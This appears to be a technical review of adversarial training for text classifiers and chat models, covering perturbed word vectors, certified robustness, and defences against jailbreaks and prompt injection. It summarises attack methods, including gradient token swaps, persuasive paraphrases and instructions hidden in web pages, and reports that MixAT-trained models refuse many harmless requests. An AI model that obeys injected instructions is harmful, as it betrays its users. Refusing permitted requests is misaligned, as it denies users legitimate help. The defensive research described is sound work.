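Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this kind of training for text. At each step they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the word vectors in a text, and add the perturbation

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

The model then learns from the original and perturbed vectors, with the same label for both. In the toy model with ε = 0.2, the perturbation moves "good" to (0.82, 0.91). The classifier labels this point negative, so training adjusts the parameters to raise its score.

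A model could make the perturbations harmless by learning word vectors so long that a step of length ε would be negligible. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the vectors so that each coordinate has a variance of 1 across the words of the training texts.

On unaltered IMDB reviews, the method lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations, which rarely line up with the gradient, lowered it only to 7.20%. A second version penalises any change in the model's predictions, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. It lowered the error rate to 5.91%.

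The researchers presented the method only as a regulariser, a technique that helps a model do better on new texts by keeping it from fitting its training data too closely. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker presumably can't access the vectors.

A rough calculation supports their caution. A perturbation of length 5 worked well on IMDB. The word vectors had 256 coordinates with a variance of about 1, so a typical vector had a length of about 16. Before this training, the cosine similarity of "good" and "bad" was 0.639, which corresponds to a distance of about 13.6. Even if the whole perturbation were applied to "good", it would move that vector less than halfway to "bad". Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, it would move each vector by only about 0.3.

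However, the training changed the word vectors in a useful way. "Bad" went from being the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth. Miyato and colleagues explain that the model has to separate such words so that a small change to a vector does not reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Perturbed vectors against real edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether training on vectors also makes a model harder to fool with real text. They adapted the method to their character-level news classifier and compared it with training on text that HotFlip had altered. The attack in the test could only swap characters:

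| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Text with random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Text altered by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed vectors gave some protection, but training on HotFlip's texts gave much more and also produced the lowest error on unaltered articles. The comparison favours HotFlip, because that classifier had trained on the same kind of edit as the test used. That can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier trained on random character changes had also seen edited text, and the attack fooled it more often than it fooled the one trained on vectors. Training on real text seems to have helped only when the gradient chose the edits.

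Even the best of the four classifiers was easy to fool. To save time during training, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per text and used it to swap a fifth of the characters at once. They tested the classifiers with HotFlip's beam search, which is slower and stronger, and they attribute much of the remaining weakness to this difference.

### Old attacks and new attacks

Samanta and Mehta also retrained their classifiers on altered texts, with results that look far better:

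| Texts and attack | Unaltered, before | Attacked, before | Unaltered, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, with genre words | 74.53% | 32.55% | 78.00% | 78.46% |
| IMDB, without genre words | 74.53% | 57.31% | 78.81% | 78.21% |
| Tweets | 63.43% | 50.10% | 61.68% | 60.07% |

With genre words, the retrained classifier was slightly more accurate on attacked reviews than on unaltered ones, which Samanta and Mehta take as evidence that it had generalised well. But they don't say that they ran the attack again on the retrained classifier, and judging by the numbers, they seem to have reused the texts that had fooled the old one. A new attack would target the retrained classifier's own weaknesses. To leave accuracy at 78.46%, it would have had to fail almost completely or correct as many mistakes as it caused.

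The improvement on unaltered reviews is also uncertain. In the same table, accuracy on these reviews fell from 74.53% to 68.14% after retraining with TextFool, which had converted almost none of the test reviews. If TextFool was as ineffective on the training reviews, retraining alone could shift accuracy by several points.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) presents A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient. It needs little enough computation for use in training, partly because it checks sentence similarity with a small model. A2T took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 reviews, compared with nearly five hours for the older TextFooler. Yoo and Qi also generated new adversarial texts only once per pass through the training data, and only for a fifth of the examples.

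They then tested BERT in two ways. First they gave the retrained model texts with which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT. Then they ran TextFooler again on the retrained model:

| Texts | Old adversarial texts classified correctly | New attack succeeds, ordinary BERT | New attack succeeds, retrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
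| Short film reviews | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, the retrained model classified most of the old adversarial texts correctly, but the new attack succeeded slightly more often than before. A score on old adversarial texts is therefore a poor measure of how well a model would resist an attacker who can try again.

Training helped more against A2T itself, whose success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 12.7%. Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%. When Yoo and Qi took the replacement words from a masked language model instead, accuracy fell to 93.05%. They suspect that these replacements often change the meaning. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the original label no longer fits, and the model trains on a mislabelled example. Small perturbations of word vectors largely avoid this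 risk.

Yoo and Qi did not include a model trained on perturbed vectors, so their experiments don't show which kind of training works better.

### Regions around the permitted words

A third approach trains on vectors but uses real words to decide which vectors to include. The developer lists the permitted substitutes for each word and draws a region around their vectors. The model then has to give the right label throughout the region, including at points that match no word.

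Suppose "decent" and "fair" are the permitted substitutes for "good". The method of Miyato and colleagues limits only the length of the perturbation, so in the toy model the perturbed vector can lie anywhere in a disc around "good" (a ball in more dimensions). A disc with a radius of 0.4 contains "decent" but not "fair", which is 0.5 away. Increasing the radius to 0.5 includes "fair", but also points such as (1.4, 1.3), in the opposite direction, where there is no word.

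In a real vocabulary the larger ball may also contain the wrong words. Before the training by Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was closer to "good" than "excellent" was. A ball around "good" large enough to include "excellent" could therefore include "bad", and the model would have to treat "good" and "bad" alike.

Two other shapes fit the substitutes more closely. One is the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all three words. The other is their convex hull, the smallest region that contains the words and the straight line between any two of its points. Here the hull is a triangle.

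To compare the shapes, take a better classifier that computes 2a − b. It gives "good" 1.0, "decent" 0.3 and "fair" 0.5, all positive, and it labels "dull" and "awful" negative. No permitted substitution can fool it. The table gives its lowest score in each region:

| Region | Area | Substitutes inside | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, radius 0.4 | 0.50 | decent | 0.11 |
| Disc, radius 0.5 | 0.79 | decent, fair | −0.12 |
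| Box | 0.24 | decent, fair | −0.10 |
| Convex hull | 0.09 | decent, fair | 0.30 |

The small disc contains no points that the classifier labels negative, but only because it leaves out one of the words. The large disc and the box both contain such points, although none of them is a word. The box's worst point, (0.6, 1.3), combines the first coordinate of "fair" with the second coordinate of "decent". Only the hull contains both substitutes and no points that the classifier labels negative.

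### Boxes and proofs

The box is larger than necessary, but it makes a proof possible. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight counter-fitted neighbours for each word, which gave the median IMDB review 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test.

Their method, interval bound propagation, follows ranges of numbers through the network instead. In the toy example, a lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and b between 0.7 and 1.3. So 2a lies between 1.2 and 2.0, −b between −1.3 and −0.7, and the score between −0.1 and 1.3. In a network, each layer's ranges are calculated from the previous layer's. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary, no combination of permitted substitutes can change the label. If it doesn't, as here, the model may or may not be vulnerable.

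In training, Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the ranges allow. They start with small boxes and gradually enlarge them. They also train an extra layer that transforms each word's vector before drawing the box, so that the substitutes fill it better. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

The resulting convolutional network classified 75.0% of IMDB reviews correctly under GeneticAttack, and for 74.2% of reviews the method proved that no permitted substitution would cause a misclassification. Under the same attack, an ordinary network scored 7.9% and one trained on random substitutions scored 35.2%. The method also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

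Jia and colleagues also considered giving a word and all its substitutes the same vector, which would make substitutions harmless. But substitutes have substitutes of their own, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would have shared one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Boxes work less well in deeper networks because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that the ranges became too wide to be useful for BERT.

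 According to that paper, from 2022, the width of the ranges grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Convex hulls

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, trained on points in the convex hull of a word's own vector and those of its substitutes. Each point is a weighted average of these vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The method adjusts the weights along the gradient to raise the loss, much as GBDA adjusts its mixtures, but it mixes only permitted words. It then trains the model to make the same prediction at the resulting point as for the original text.

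As with GBDA, a mixture of two word vectors can fool a network even when neither word would. An attack fails if it relies on such a mixture, because it needs real words. The problem is less serious for a defender, since training on some harmless points mainly takes extra time and perhaps lowers accuracy somewhat.

Dong and colleagues compared the main approaches on IMDB. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered reviews, followed by accuracy under GeneticAttack:

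| Training | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% / 1.0% | 87.2% / 7.0% |
| Ball around each word | 84.6% / 20.1% | 84.5% / 36.7% |
| Words chosen by first-order estimate | 83.2% / 72.5% | 80.3% / 51.2% |
| Box | 76.8% / 64.7% | 81.0% / 75.0% |
| Convex hull | 82.5% / 79.0% | 81.7% / 78.2% |

The ball gave by far the weakest protection, even at the best of the several radii the researchers tried. It was also the only defence that made no use of real words. The box and the hull had an advantage because they were built from the same list of substitutes that the attack used. The hull's lead over training on actual words depends on the attack. For the convolutional network, it was 27 points under GeneticAttack but only about 2 under PWWS (76.2% against 74.1%). Unlike the box, the hull comes with no proof that a stronger search would fail.

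A further experiment suggests that staying close to real words helps even inside the hull. Dong and colleagues penalize the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all words have equal weight. With the penalty, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS and from 80.6% to 82.2% on unaltered reviews. When the penalty was too strong, the training perturbations became less effective and accuracy under GeneticAttack fell again.

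Much of the protection comes from the word vectors. A new LSTM that used the vectors from hull training, with the rest of it trained normally, classified 73.4% of reviews correctly under attack, compared with 7.9% for one with GloVe vectors. Hull training also raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### Chat models

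For large language models, the choice between training on perturbed vectors and training on real text depends mostly on how much computation each requires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) states that recent work perturbs vectors because generating adversarial prompts takes so much computation. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that perturbing vectors makes models considerably more resistant to real-text attacks and takes orders of magnitude less computation.

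There is also some theory for why training on perturbed vectors might protect against real-token attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error that these attacks can cause in a simplified transformer, and the bound falls as the perturbations in training get larger. Real chat models are far more complicated, so the result explains how the protection could arise but does not guarantee it.

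The experiments in *MixAT* (2025) compare the two kinds of training directly. The task is different from classifying reviews, because an attack succeeds here if it gets a model to comply with a harmful request. One method perturbs the vectors of such requests and trains the model to refuse them. Another trains on persuasive paraphrases. MixAT combines them by perturbing the vectors of the paraphrases. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests got through with at least one of seven kinds of prompt, including the plain request:

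| Model | No added defence | Vectors only | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5–70% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Neither method did well alone, and each was weaker against a different attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient's token swaps succeeded on 5–12.5% of requests after training on perturbed vectors, compared with 52.5–80% after training on paraphrases. Paraphrased requests succeeded 25–40% of the time after training on perturbed vectors, compared with 2.5–35% after training on paraphrases. Perturbing vectors thus protected the models well against the odd strings of tokens that an attacker finds with gradients. It protected them less against fluent paraphrases, perhaps because a paraphrase changes too many words at once to lie near the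 original vectors.

Some of MixAT's protection comes from refusing too much. Llama 3 complied with 98% of a set of harmless requests before MixAT training and 40% afterwards. It complied with 48.4% after training on perturbed vectors alone, and with 84.4% after training on paraphrases.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result for training on perturbed vectors. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into the hidden instructions, moved the vectors along the gradient for five or ten steps, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the altered instructions. Six versions of this training reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to between 2.2% and 7.0%. Training on fixed text attacks reduced it to 1.8%. In the worst case, training on vectors also cut the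 model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 46.5% to 25.9%.

The test attacks were fixed texts too, which favours the model trained on fixed texts. That model's 1.8% is also a poor measure of its security. Chen and colleagues note that attacks which adapt to the model have succeeded more than 95% of the time against an earlier defence trained this way. They therefore trained on injections that a language model had refined over up to 240 attempts each. An adaptive attack then succeeded in 29.2% of cases with the same training objective and in 12.3% with their improved objective. They report no adaptive attacks on the models trained on vectors, so it is unclear how these would have compared.
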